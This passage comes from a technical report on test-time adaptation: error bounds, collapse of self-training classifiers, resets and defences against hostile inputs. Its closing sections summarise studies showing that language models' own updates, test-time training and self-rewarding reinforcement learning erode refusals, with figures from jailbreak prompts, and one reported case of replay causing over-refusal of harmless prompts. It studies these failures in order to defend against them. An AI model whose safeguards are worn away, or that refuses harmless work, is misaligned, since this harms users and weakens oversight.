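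The class also needs a finite VC dimension, d, which measures how flexibly its classifiers can label inputs. With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs, the algorithm accepts and misclassifies at most a share 2ε of the new inputs, and refuses at most a share ε of inputs like the old ones, where

ε = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For a linear classifier with ten features, d is 11. At 95% confidence, 30,000 inputs of each kind give limits of 36% for errors and 18% for refusals. A million of each lower the limits to about 7% and 4%. But the refusal limit applies only to inputs like the old ones, so the van could refuse every picture in thick fog and still satisfy the theorem.

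Rejectron runs for at most 1/ε rounds, but each round requires a search for the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be intractable even for simple classes. Noise also weakens the possible guarantees. If the best classifier has a 1% error rate in both conditions, the combined rate of errors and refusals that any method can guarantee is at least on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%.

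The guarantee can still hold over repeated use, because the algorithm can start again from the original labelled data for each batch. The developer has to divide the 5% risk of failure among the batches, which widens the limits only slightly. But if the system adds its own pseudo-labels to the labelled data, the true rule may no longer match every label, so the proof no longer applies.

### Certifying a whole batch or none of it

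*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject an entire set of new inputs. If the learner accepts them, its classifier has low error on them with high probability. It must also accept, with high probability, whenever the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of features and of their products. If the moments of the new inputs are close enough to those of the training inputs, the learner fits a polynomial to the labelled data and accepts. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, the learner must compare about 4.6 million averages. Run times depend heavily on the kind of classifier and on the distribution of the training inputs. In the table, d is now the number of features, ε is the permitted error, and O and Ω hide constants.

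| Classifier | Training inputs | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a boundary through the centre | Log-concave, a family that includes the bell curve | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any linear, if one is perfect on old and new data | Bell curve | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any linear, with noisy answers | Bell curve or random bits | About d^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
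| Convex region | Bell curve | At least 2^Ω(d) |

With noisy answers and a permitted error of 10%, 1/ε² is 100, so that method is impractical for data with many features. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, and its run times match the best known for ordinary learning when the training inputs are bounded.

The definition allows the learner to reject after the slightest change. Fog lowers average edge strength, so a test that compares averages would reject the foggy pictures. It would accept the icy ones, and the certificate would be wrong. When answers are noisy or have changed, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

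Each new batch needs its own test and its own share of the failure risk. The learner fits its classifier to the labelled data afresh for each batch, so errors don't carry over. This also means that the certificate covers only the classifier the learner produces, which excludes a model that has been updated by many entropy-minimisation steps.

### Results from 2026

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that rejecting single pictures and rejecting whole batches are computationally equivalent if the training inputs can have any distribution. An efficient method for certifying even linear classifiers in this setting would therefore solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so researchers don't expect to find one without restricting the training inputs. The paper avoids this difficulty by letting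 the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new batch. The learner can then learn linear classifiers efficiently and abstain where necessary. A developer could collect such labels before release.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, make abstaining much faster for several kinds of classifier when the training distribution is a known, well-behaved one. Their method repeatedly removes regions that contain far more new inputs than old ones. It also yields a tolerant form of batch certification, which has to accept small shifts. If η is the permitted refusal rate on old inputs, the share of new inputs that the method accepts and misclassifies is at most

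λ(new) + ( λ(old) + lowest training error ) / η + ε,

where λ(old) and λ(new) are the two parts of λ. With η at 10%, λ(new) at 2% and both terms in the brackets at 0.5%, the limit is 12% plus ε. A small amount of noise in the old data therefore becomes a large allowance for error in the new.

The newest result applies to any classifier, including an adapted one. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defines shift multiaccuracy error. It is the largest value, across a class of reference classifiers, of the rate at which the model disagrees with the reference on new inputs minus the reference's error on the old data. Suppose two references have errors of 4% and 6% on the old data, and the van's model disagrees with them on 9% and 7% of the foggy pictures. The differences are 5% and 1%, so the shift multiaccuracy error is 5%.

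The model can only be wrong where it disagrees with a reference or where that reference is wrong too. It follows that

error on new inputs ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

If the first reference is wrong on 2% of foggy pictures, λ is at most 4% + 2% = 6%, and the model's error is at most 11%. This bound leaves out one term of the standard bound, the lowest training error in the class. A developer can also reduce the shift multiaccuracy error directly, because calculating it takes no new labels, though it can be slow for a large class.

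An update that lowers it lowers the ceiling on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. The ceiling also includes λ, which Stavropoulos says nobody can generally estimate without labels from the new conditions. If the dark sheen now means ice, and both references are wrong about 30% of the pictures, λ rises to 34% and the ceiling to 39%, but every number the van can calculate stays the same.

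### A hundred labels on disputed pictures

Labelling a few of the disputed pictures can show whether the update helped. The change in the error rate depends only on D and q, so labels for the pictures on which the models agree aren't needed. Suppose a person labels 100 of the 1,000 disputed pictures, chosen at random, and finds that the adapted model is right on 70 of them. By Hoeffding's formula, q is above about 57.8% with 95% confidence, so the update reduced errors on this set of pictures. The best estimate of the reduction is 5% × 0.4, or 2 percentage points. If the person had instead chosen the 100 from all 20,000 pictures, only about five of them would have been disputed.

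The labeller should also record the kind of mistake, because 70 fewer false alarms over shadows wouldn't make up for 30 fallen branches that the adapted model now misses.

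## Do small errors accumulate over long use?

A hundred labels can show whether one update helped, but each of the van's 600 daily updates starts from the parameters produced by the previous one. If the errors in those updates pointed in random directions, many would cancel out. With entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling, they often don't cancel out, because the model that made an error also produces the training signal for the next update.

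Repeated updates can cause collapse, in which the model's predictions become nearly useless, often while remaining highly confident. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines collapse more broadly, counting a model as collapsed once it is less accurate than it was before any updates. A model that has collapsed in this sense may still get many answers right.

### Six minutes of empty road

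Suppose the van's classifier gives pictures of a clear road a hazard logit of −2 and pictures of a fallen branch a logit of +1, so it classifies both correctly. The van then drives for six minutes, and every picture shows a clear road. After each batch, an entropy step of size 1 updates a single shift that is added to every logit.

| Batches learned | Shared shift | Hazard probability, clear road | Hazard probability, fallen branch |
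|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 73% |
| 2 | −0.41 | 8% | 64% |
| 4 | −0.76 | 6% | 56% |
| 6 | −1.05 | 5% | 49% |

The classifier made no mistakes in those six minutes, and its entropy fell by half, but it now classifies the next fallen branch as "clear". Entropy minimisation then makes it more confident in that label, so the one picture that could have corrected the drift adds to it. Pseudo-labelling creates the same loop because the wrong label becomes the training target. Training on it increases the model's confidence in that label, and similar pictures start to get the same wrong label. Real step sizes are much smaller than 1, so the drift takes longer.

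In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues ran Tent on batches that each contained a single class. Accuracy collapsed with two of the three step sizes they tried, and the entropy curves alone did not clearly show which runs were failing.

### A batch with only one class

Re-estimating normalisation statistics can cause errors even without a gradient step. Suppose an internal signal averages +1 for one class and −1 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. A classifier that picks the first class whenever the signal is positive is correct about 84% of the time. In a batch with equal numbers of both classes, the mean is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. If the batch holds only the first class, the mean is about +1, and subtracting it centres the signals on zero. Half of them are then negative, so accuracy drops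 to 50%.

Partial imbalance also lowers accuracy. If nine pictures in ten belong to the first class, the batch mean is 0.8 and accuracy falls to about 62%. Small batches have a similar problem even when the classes are equally common. The mean of four random pictures is typically off from zero by about 0.7, and an error of that size lowers accuracy to 79%. With 64 pictures the typical error is 0.18, which barely lowers accuracy.

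If the system recomputes its statistics for every batch, these errors disappear as soon as a balanced batch arrives. They last only if the model also trains on the wrong answers they cause.

Networks that normalise each picture separately avoid this problem, but a gradient computed from a few pictures is still noisy. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's results on such a network varied a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16, and much less from 16 to 128. Some newer methods depend less on batch size. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) had almost the same accuracy with single pictures as with batches of 64, although it improved on the unadapted model by only 1.7 percentage points.

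### Settings tuned for one road

Boudiaf and colleagues also examined how well a developer can choose settings, such as the step size, before knowing the conditions of use. They built 12 scenarios from three image collections, varying whether the classes were equally frequent and whether the images arrived shuffled or in runs of related images. They then tuned Tent's settings for each scenario and tested them in the other 11.

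Settings tuned on shuffled pictures with uneven class frequencies gained 3 points in that scenario, but lost 66 points compared with no adaptation when pictures from the same collection arrived one class at a time. Even the settings with the best average over all 12 scenarios did worse than no adaptation in later tests on three versions of the same network. Tent averaged 38.4% with those settings, while the unadapted models averaged 51.0%.

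A developer needs labels to tune the settings properly, and the van has none. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) reports that choosing settings without labels can change which method performs best. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) still call choosing them an open challenge, citing Boudiaf's study and a 2023 study by Zhao and others.

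### Seven and a half million pictures

Early tests were too short to show whether a method would eventually fail. Press and colleagues therefore built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one kind of damage to the pictures gradually fades as another grows. Each run has 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as the longest standard test. In batches of 64, that is about 117,000 updates, or 195 of the van's ten-hour days. They kept the difficulty steady within each run so that any fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation, not from harder pictures.

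These are the average accuracies of a ResNet-50:

| Method | Shorter test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

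ETA, which is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source parameters, did very well on the shorter test but fell to 1.1% accuracy on the medium version of CCC. Of the published methods that took gradient steps, only EATA stayed above the source model, except on a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% and the source model scored 42.0%. RDumb, a simple baseline added by Press and colleagues, learns like ETA but restores the source parameters every 1,000 updates.

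Recomputing statistics for each batch, without gradient steps, did not cause collapse here. It improves accuracy less than the best methods do, but it doesn't carry mistakes from one batch to the next.

Press and colleagues also tracked the size of the parameters in a run without resets. Their size kept increasing, but the explosive growth came only after accuracy had collapsed. If a safety case requires a review when parameters move too far from the source, that review could therefore come too late.

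### An average that loses its anchor

CoTTA, a method from 2022, tries to make pseudo-labels more reliable by keeping two copies of the model. One copy, called the student, learns from each batch. The other, the teacher, supplies the training targets and changes slowly:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

With β at the usual 0.999, a single bad update barely affects the teacher. CoTTA also resets 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step, so a given weight goes about 1,000 updates between resets.

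Sójka and colleagues explain why the averaging only postpones collapse. After n updates, the source parameters' direct share of the teacher is β^n. For the van, that share is 55% after one day and 5% after five. The rest comes from past students. Whatever they learned from wrong targets makes the teacher worse, and the teacher then gives the next student worse targets.

One experiment tested whether errors accumulate by repeating a standard sequence of corrupted ImageNet images 20 times. With CoTTA's training objective and a moving teacher, but none of its other safeguards, accuracy was 27.3% over one pass and 7.9% over 20. With the teacher fixed at the source parameters, accuracy was 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. A second objective, which compares internal representations instead of answers, also did worse over 20 passes with a moving teacher. Avoiding pseudo-labels is therefore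 not enough to prevent errors from accumulating if the training target still comes from a changing model.

They then compared complete methods, including CCC runs at a single level of difficulty:

| Method | 20 passes, batches of 64 | 20 passes, batches of 10 | CCC, batches of 64 | CCC, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Tent | 11.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
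| CoTTA | 52.8% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 17.3% |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 27.6% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| SAR | 39.9% | 30.6% | 22.3% | 20.3% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 37.8% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| EATA | 43.3% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| RDumb | 41.7% | 34.3% | 37.0% | 28.1% |

Four methods with moving teachers fell at least a point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases across five benchmarks and two batch sizes. With fixed teachers, this happened in three cases. PeTTA, a method designed for long-term stability, fell below the source model on CCC.

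CoTTA's 52.8% is the best result in the table, and keeping its teacher fixed makes that result 17 points worse. But the share of pictures that the source model got right and CoTTA got wrong rose with every pass, even while overall accuracy was high. In another experiment, a teacher that updated very slowly beat a fixed one over 20 passes but did much worse over 100, so a developer who stopped testing after 20 would have chosen the wrong one for longer use.

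### What a reset throws away

Restoring the source parameters removes all accumulated errors, along with everything useful the model has learned since release. RDumb loses little by this because its learning rule reaches its best accuracy after only about 200 updates. In tuning tests, accuracy was similar with a reset every 1,000 updates (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with a reset every 125.

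The loss is larger when old conditions return. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* repeated four severe kinds of damage 20 times. A method with periodic resets scored 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last. The paper's own method, ASR, rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

ASR resets layers only when the predictions in a batch are more concentrated in a few classes than they have been recently. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where wrong labels do damage first, and resets more layers when the concentration is greater. On the hardest version of CCC, ASR still misclassified most images, but its accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets and 1.3% for the source model.

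A model in a van on an empty road also gives the same answer repeatedly, and correctly. ASR allows for this by comparing each batch with a running average, which rises when one answer is common. It still raises some false alarms, but in one test stream accuracy improved when the researchers made them more frequent, perhaps because a batch dominated by one class is poor training data anyway.

A full nightly reset is cruder than a partial one but better for assurance, because it lets the 3% ceiling from the replay test apply again the next day. A partial reset never quite returns to the source model, so the developer would need much longer replays to support the same claim. But if the model collapses at nine in the morning, a nightly reset won't correct it until that night.

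### Pulling the model back

A gentler remedy is to mix a little of the source model into the parameters after every update:

new parameters = (1 − m) × updated parameters + m × source parameters.

Like the contractive rules described earlier, this limits how far a parameter can drift. If every update moves the parameter by 0.001 in the same direction and m is 0.01, it never gets further than about 0.1 from its source value. The limit also prevents the model from making a large change when the new conditions require one.

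ROID, which averages in this way, scored 12.5% on the hardest version of CCC in the tests reported with ASR. CMF, a variant that also lets the stored source parameters follow the current model, scored 0.9%, below the unadapted source model's 1.3%. As with the teachers, the anchor works better if it doesn't move. But a fixed anchor doesn't always beat the source model. On a vision transformer, ROID averaged 14.3%, with large variation between runs, below the source model's 14.8%.

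### Skipping doubtful pictures

EATA skips pictures with high entropy. It also skips those whose predictions resemble the model's earlier ones, which should help on a long empty road. SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also drops high-entropy pictures, and it restores the source parameters if average entropy falls suspiciously low. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds constraints on the internal representation to keep it from collapsing.

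Filtering means that the model learns least from the pictures it finds hardest, which in thick fog may be most of them. Confident mistakes, such as those on ice, still get through. ETA uses the same two filters as EATA and still collapsed, so EATA's better result in the CCC tests came from its penalty for leaving the source parameters, not from the filtering. That penalty isn't fully dependable either. EATA's accuracy on the hardest version of CCC was 8.7% in Press and colleagues' tests, but only 0.8% in the ASR tests, which used a different implementation.

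### Correcting the answers instead

Boudiaf and colleagues leave the parameters alone and adjust the predictions. Their method, LAME, assumes that pictures with similar internal representations probably have the same answer. It repeatedly computes

score = source probability × exp( sum of similarity × neighbour's probability )

for each possible answer, and rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the source model gives a picture a 45% probability of showing a hazard, and its only close neighbour, with a similarity of 1, has a probability of 95%. After one round the first picture's probability rises to about 67%, and the answer changes to "hazard". If the neighbour is wrong, the correction spreads the error, but only within that batch.

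When related pictures arrived together, LAME improved accuracy by 6.7 points on average and used about half the time and memory of methods that change parameters. On shuffled pictures with balanced classes it didn't help, and in the worst cases it lowered accuracy by about half a point. LAME can't improve the network's detection of edges in fog, because it doesn't change the internal representation.

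LAME doesn't change the parameters the developer tested, but the old error bound doesn't automatically apply, because the model's answer for a picture now depends on the other pictures in its batch. The developer therefore has to test LAME on batches like those the van will encounter.

### Hostile inputs

Hostile inputs can also degrade an adapting classifier's answers, including its later answers to ordinary inputs. Koziak and Guo (2026) propose a defence called SAFER in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. It makes four altered copies of each picture, for example by blurring it, and compares the internal representations of all five versions. It discards the version that agrees least with the others and combines the predictions for the rest. The adaptation method then uses the combined prediction for both its answer and its update.

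On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Tent's accuracy on a stream of entirely hostile inputs was 27.8%. Adding SAFER raised it to 79.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures only from 85.4% to 84.6%. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs gave 75.8% on the hostile stream, so a simpler method can provide much of the benefit. A fixed model hardened during training scored about 58% on both kinds of stream.

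SAFER reduces ordinary accuracy more on other data, lowering Tent's from 73.4% to 68.6% on OfficeHome, a collection of real-world photographs. Processing five versions of each picture also takes about five times as much computation, although two altered copies provide most of the protection. An earlier defence, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with a median, which a few bad inputs can't move far. It gave little or no protection on the fully hostile stream, where the bad inputs were not a minority.

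The main results assume an adversary with no access to the deployed model. SAFER failed in a test where the attack took the defence into account, so a developer can't treat these results as a guarantee.

### From pictures to other systems

All the long-stream results above come from image classifiers. Sójka and colleagues report that fixed teachers also help in semantic segmentation, another image task, in which a model labels every pixel. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) found stable results across batch sizes on sensor data, but its updates were episodic, so errors could not build up from one to the next.

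For other systems, we have to argue from the mechanism. Language models should mostly avoid the batch-mean problem because they usually normalise each input separately. But the feedback loop doesn't depend on batch normalisation, since vision transformers that don't use batch normalisation also collapsed on CCC. Any language model that trains on its own majority vote has such a loop.

By contrast, a model that learns to predict its users' text trains on what people wrote, so its wrong answers don't automatically become training targets. They can still become targets if users paste them into later prompts. None of these studies measured how far such a model drifts over months of use.

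## Does a language model's safety training survive its own updates?

A chatbot that keeps learning from its users might get better at answering their questions but also more willing to answer ones it should refuse. Developers teach refusals by adjusting the same weights that hold the model's grammar, facts and coding skill, so a later update can weaken the refusals even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety.

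Whether safety training survives an update depends on the same inner-product condition that applies to any side task. Suppose that, for two shared parameters, the gradient of the error in predicting a user's prompt is (2, −1) and the gradient of the refusal error is (0, 1). The refusal error is high when the model assigns a low probability to a proper refusal. The inner product of the two gradients is −1, so a step that improves the prediction weakens the refusal. Ordinary test-time training never calculates the refusal gradient, so it can't avoid such steps.

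Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, cite two reasons from earlier research to expect updates to weaken safety training. First, a model's original training text far outweighs its safety examples, and further training tends to pull the model back towards how it behaved before safety training. Second, safety seems to hold only inside a "safety basin", a region of parameter values with sharp edges, so a model might absorb several small updates without visible harm and then abruptly stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers estimate the size of this basin by trying random changes to the parameters, so unlike a certified region, the estimate cannot guarantee that any particular update is safe.

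### Learning to predict a harmful request

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested whether a few small updates can weaken refusals. They gave seven open-weight models 50 harmful requests in plain wording. For each request, they first trained the model for one to ten gradient steps to predict the words of the request. The adapted model then answered ten times, and the software restored the source model before the next request. The training text contained no harmful answers.

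A request counted as fulfilled if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. These are the shares of requests fulfilled when the updates changed only a small adapter:

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
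| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The paper's headline figure is an average rise from 4% to 17%, measured for each model at the number of steps that did the most damage. When the updates changed all the weights, Llama 3 8B rose from 2% to 24%. The two largest models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, changed little.

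### Twelve requests out of fifty

Llama 3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is only two extra requests out of 50. The change in Llama 3 8B is harder to attribute to chance. It fulfilled one request (2%) before the updates and 12 (24%) after them. If the updates had made no difference, a request fulfilled only once would have been equally likely to be fulfilled before or after them, and the probability of an increase at least as lopsided as 12 against 1 would be about 1 in 600. The 24% is the highest of eight results for this model (four step counts, with and without the adapter), but the probability is still below 1.5% after adjusting for that.

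Sampling ten answers per request can make a slight weakening look dramatic. A model that refuses 99.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in ten, and one that refuses 98% of the time has an 18% chance. In Llama 3 8B, though, the weakening was large and limited to 12 requests. After two steps on all its weights, 76 of its 500 answers (15.2%) were harmful, all of them in response to those 12 requests, with which it complied about six times in ten.

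Using peak values is a more serious weakness. A company wouldn't pick the number of steps that maximises harmful compliance, and at any fixed number the average is lower than 17%. At ten steps it is 5.7%, or 20 of 350 requests, compared with 14 before the updates, and that difference could easily be chance. But the company wouldn't know which numbers to avoid, since one step was harmless for Llama 3 8B and the worst choice for Qwen2.5 7B.

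A lower rate at ten steps doesn't necessarily mean that more training restored refusals. A model that trains repeatedly on one short text can start producing gibberish or repeating the request, and a language model acting as judge may mistake this for compliance. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such answers, and the standard judge classified all of them as harmful. They therefore added a second check that counts garbled answers as safe. The rates above include this correction, so a lower rate could partly mean that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

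The judge also makes mistakes on coherent answers. It wrongly classed 21 of 300 human-labelled answers as harmful. If it made mistakes this often on refusals, the source models would have had high harmfulness rates before any update, but four of the seven scored 2% or less. The judge must therefore recognise plain refusals reliably, though it may do worse on the odder answers of an adapted model.

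The larger models' resistance may not be dependable either. Antonelli and colleagues took the settings for the two larger models from smaller ones instead of tuning them separately. On a second set of 100 requests, both again stayed near their starting points, but on 48 requests for especially dangerous technical knowledge, Qwen3 32B rose from 10% to 25%. In a more reassuring test through a commercial fine-tuning service, learning to predict the prompt left both Qwen3 8B and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B at 0%.

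Some of the change may be a general shift towards compliance. Llama 3 8B refused 30% of a set of harmless requests before the updates and 10% after two steps with the adapter. But Qwen2.5 7B refused more harmless requests after one step (7%, up from 2%), although it also fulfilled more harmful ones.

The experiment leaves two gaps that matter for a system in everyday use. Each model trained on the harmful request it was about to answer, so the results don't show what happens when it learns from recipes or spreadsheets. The software also discarded every update after the answer, so the results can't show whether damage accumulates. Deliberate steering raises harmful compliance further, including when updates persist through a conversation. In that setting, *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average rise of 13 points over matched conversations without updates.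 Most of that rise disappeared when the model learned from unrelated or harmless text instead.

### Voting on whether to refuse

Test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model rewards its own most common answer, can make the model refuse more or less often. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to five models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models trained on competition mathematics for 250 steps of eight questions each and kept every update. Runs that also included jailbreak prompts or ordinary instructions lasted 350 steps, so that the models still saw as much mathematics. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate on jailbreak prompts not used in training.

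| Model | Before | Mathematics only | With jailbreak prompts | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Mathematics alone barely affected refusals. The changes were also small on two other collections of jailbreak prompts, except that Llama 3.2 3B's rate fell from 35% to 5% on one of them.

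Khattar and colleagues attribute the safety gains from practising on jailbreak prompts to amplification, in which the vote rewards whatever the model already tends to do. A model that usually refuses a certain kind of prompt is rewarded for refusing, so it refuses more often. By the same logic, a model that usually complies should comply more often, and Qwen2.5 1.5B did so on one collection of prompts, where its compliance rate rose from 82% to 94%. This was the only increase among 15 combinations of model and collection, compared with 13 decreases.

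Training didn't always reinforce a model's initial tendency to comply. Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74% of the prompts in that same collection before training and none afterwards. This may be because the software treats the last word or symbol of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while the endings of harmful answers vary widely. If 24 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending, and the other 40 comply but have dozens of different endings, refusal wins with just over a third of the answers. If so, some of the improvement in safety is an accident of the scoring, and a developer who changed how votes are counted might lose it.

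The improvement also came with lower scores in mathematics. Practice raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 22% to 31.5% without jailbreak prompts, but left it between 18% and 22% with them. In the worst case, Llama 3 8B's score dropped to zero. Khattar and colleagues found that some models had begun to give nearly the same response to many different problems, such as calling each one a classic problem whose answer is 0.

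The results for ordinary instructions are the most relevant to everyday use. Adding 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics practice raised harmful compliance in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models earned rewards for following instructions and then followed harmful ones more readily. The evidence of an increase is convincing for three of the models, whose rates rose by 11 to 16 points. Qwen2.5 1.5B's final rate of 25% is within the range seen during its practice on mathematics alone, and Llama 3 8B's rate rose by only two points.

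Giving a reward only when the winning answer is a number can limit these effects. In a test on Qwen2.5 0.5B that included jailbreak prompts, this prevented both the change in refusals and the drop in mathematical performance. However, it failed against deliberate misuse, and it restricts learning to questions with numerical answers, which few people ask a chatbot.

### Rehearsing refusals

If refusals fade because a model forgets them, methods against forgetting might preserve them. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested this on ordinary fine-tuning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. They taught Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks, including school mathematics and programming. They compared several ways of protecting the earlier lesson:

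- Dark experience replay (DER) keeps a small store of harmful requests, along with the scores the safe model gave to each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it penalises any change in those scores.
- Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) keeps similar examples but uses them to correct the direction of each step. With the gradients from the start of this section, it would change the prediction gradient from (2, −1) to (2, 0), so that a small step no longer raises the refusal error.
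- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples during fine-tuning. It estimates how much each weight matters for safety and charges a penalty for moving it: importance × (new value − safe value)².
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) runs the safe model and the new one on the same task examples and penalises differences between their internal representations.

The first and third columns of figures are harmful-compliance rates, so lower is better.

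| Method | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful compliance after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

Methods that rehearse safety examples clearly did better than EWC, which gave little protection after training on mathematics and badly hurt programming performance. EWC penalises changes to important weights, so it depends on the developer being able to tell which weights matter, whereas replay checks the behaviour directly.

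Replay and LwF differed more clearly when harmful examples contaminated the mathematics data. At 10% contamination, harmful compliance was 2.3% with DER and 2.7% with LwF. At 20%, it was 3.5% with DER but 55.6% with LwF. LwF has no safety examples of its own and compares the two models only on the user's data, so it has little means of preserving safe behaviour when those data are bad.

However, replay made the model overcautious. After fine-tuning on the mathematics data with 10% contamination, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that only looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF. Replay doesn't need many stored examples. Cutting the store from 250 to 50 raised the rate of compliance with harmful prompts only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

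### Leaving out the examples that pull hardest

Bach and colleagues protect a model's refusals without stored safety examples, by choosing which examples it learns from. Their method first drops examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low. It then keeps the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. The size of an example's gradient measures how strongly the example pushes on the model's weights.

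The training examples that produce the largest gradients often have very short answers, such as a single category, where a chatbot would normally write a paragraph. In one comparison, training on these examples made a model's answers more like those it gave before safety training. Capping the size of every gradient hardly helped, so large steps aren't the only cause of the damage.

The main test fine-tuned three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the harmful-compliance rates, averaged over the stages of training:

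| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random examples | EWC | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

The fairest comparison is with random examples, because learning from fewer examples is itself safer. Compared with that baseline, selection still cuts the rate of harmful compliance by about half or more. But the remaining 18.3% for Llama is far from safe, and the rates varied widely between stages. The method also takes about 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered harmful compliance further, to 3.0% for Qwen3 4B, but reduced task performance by one to two points.

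These methods may not work equally well for test-time updates, because both papers tested only fine-tuning with correct answers supplied. Replay would be easier to transfer, because the developer can prepare the safety examples before release and users' inputs need no labels. However, rehearsing those examples at every update would slow the system down. Choosing examples by gradient size is harder if the model learns from one prompt at a time, since there is no batch to choose from. It also conflicts with the perplexity-based method of Hu and colleagues, which gives the most weight to the prompts that the model predicts worst. Those prompts are likely to produce large gradients, so the weighting that helps the model learn a new subject quickly could also weaken its refusals.

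The kind of update seems to matter as much as the protection. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised compliance with harmful requests to 66% in Alssum and colleagues' tests, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left it almost unchanged in Khattar and colleagues'. The models and tests differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it writes, and this may preserve its refusals.

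### How a model's values might change in use

Refusals are easy to count, but a model could keep refusing dangerous requests while its broader aims changed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence on LessWrong, argues that this could happen to future agents in several ways and gives some suggestive examples. No experiment has yet shown a deployed model's values changing in these ways.

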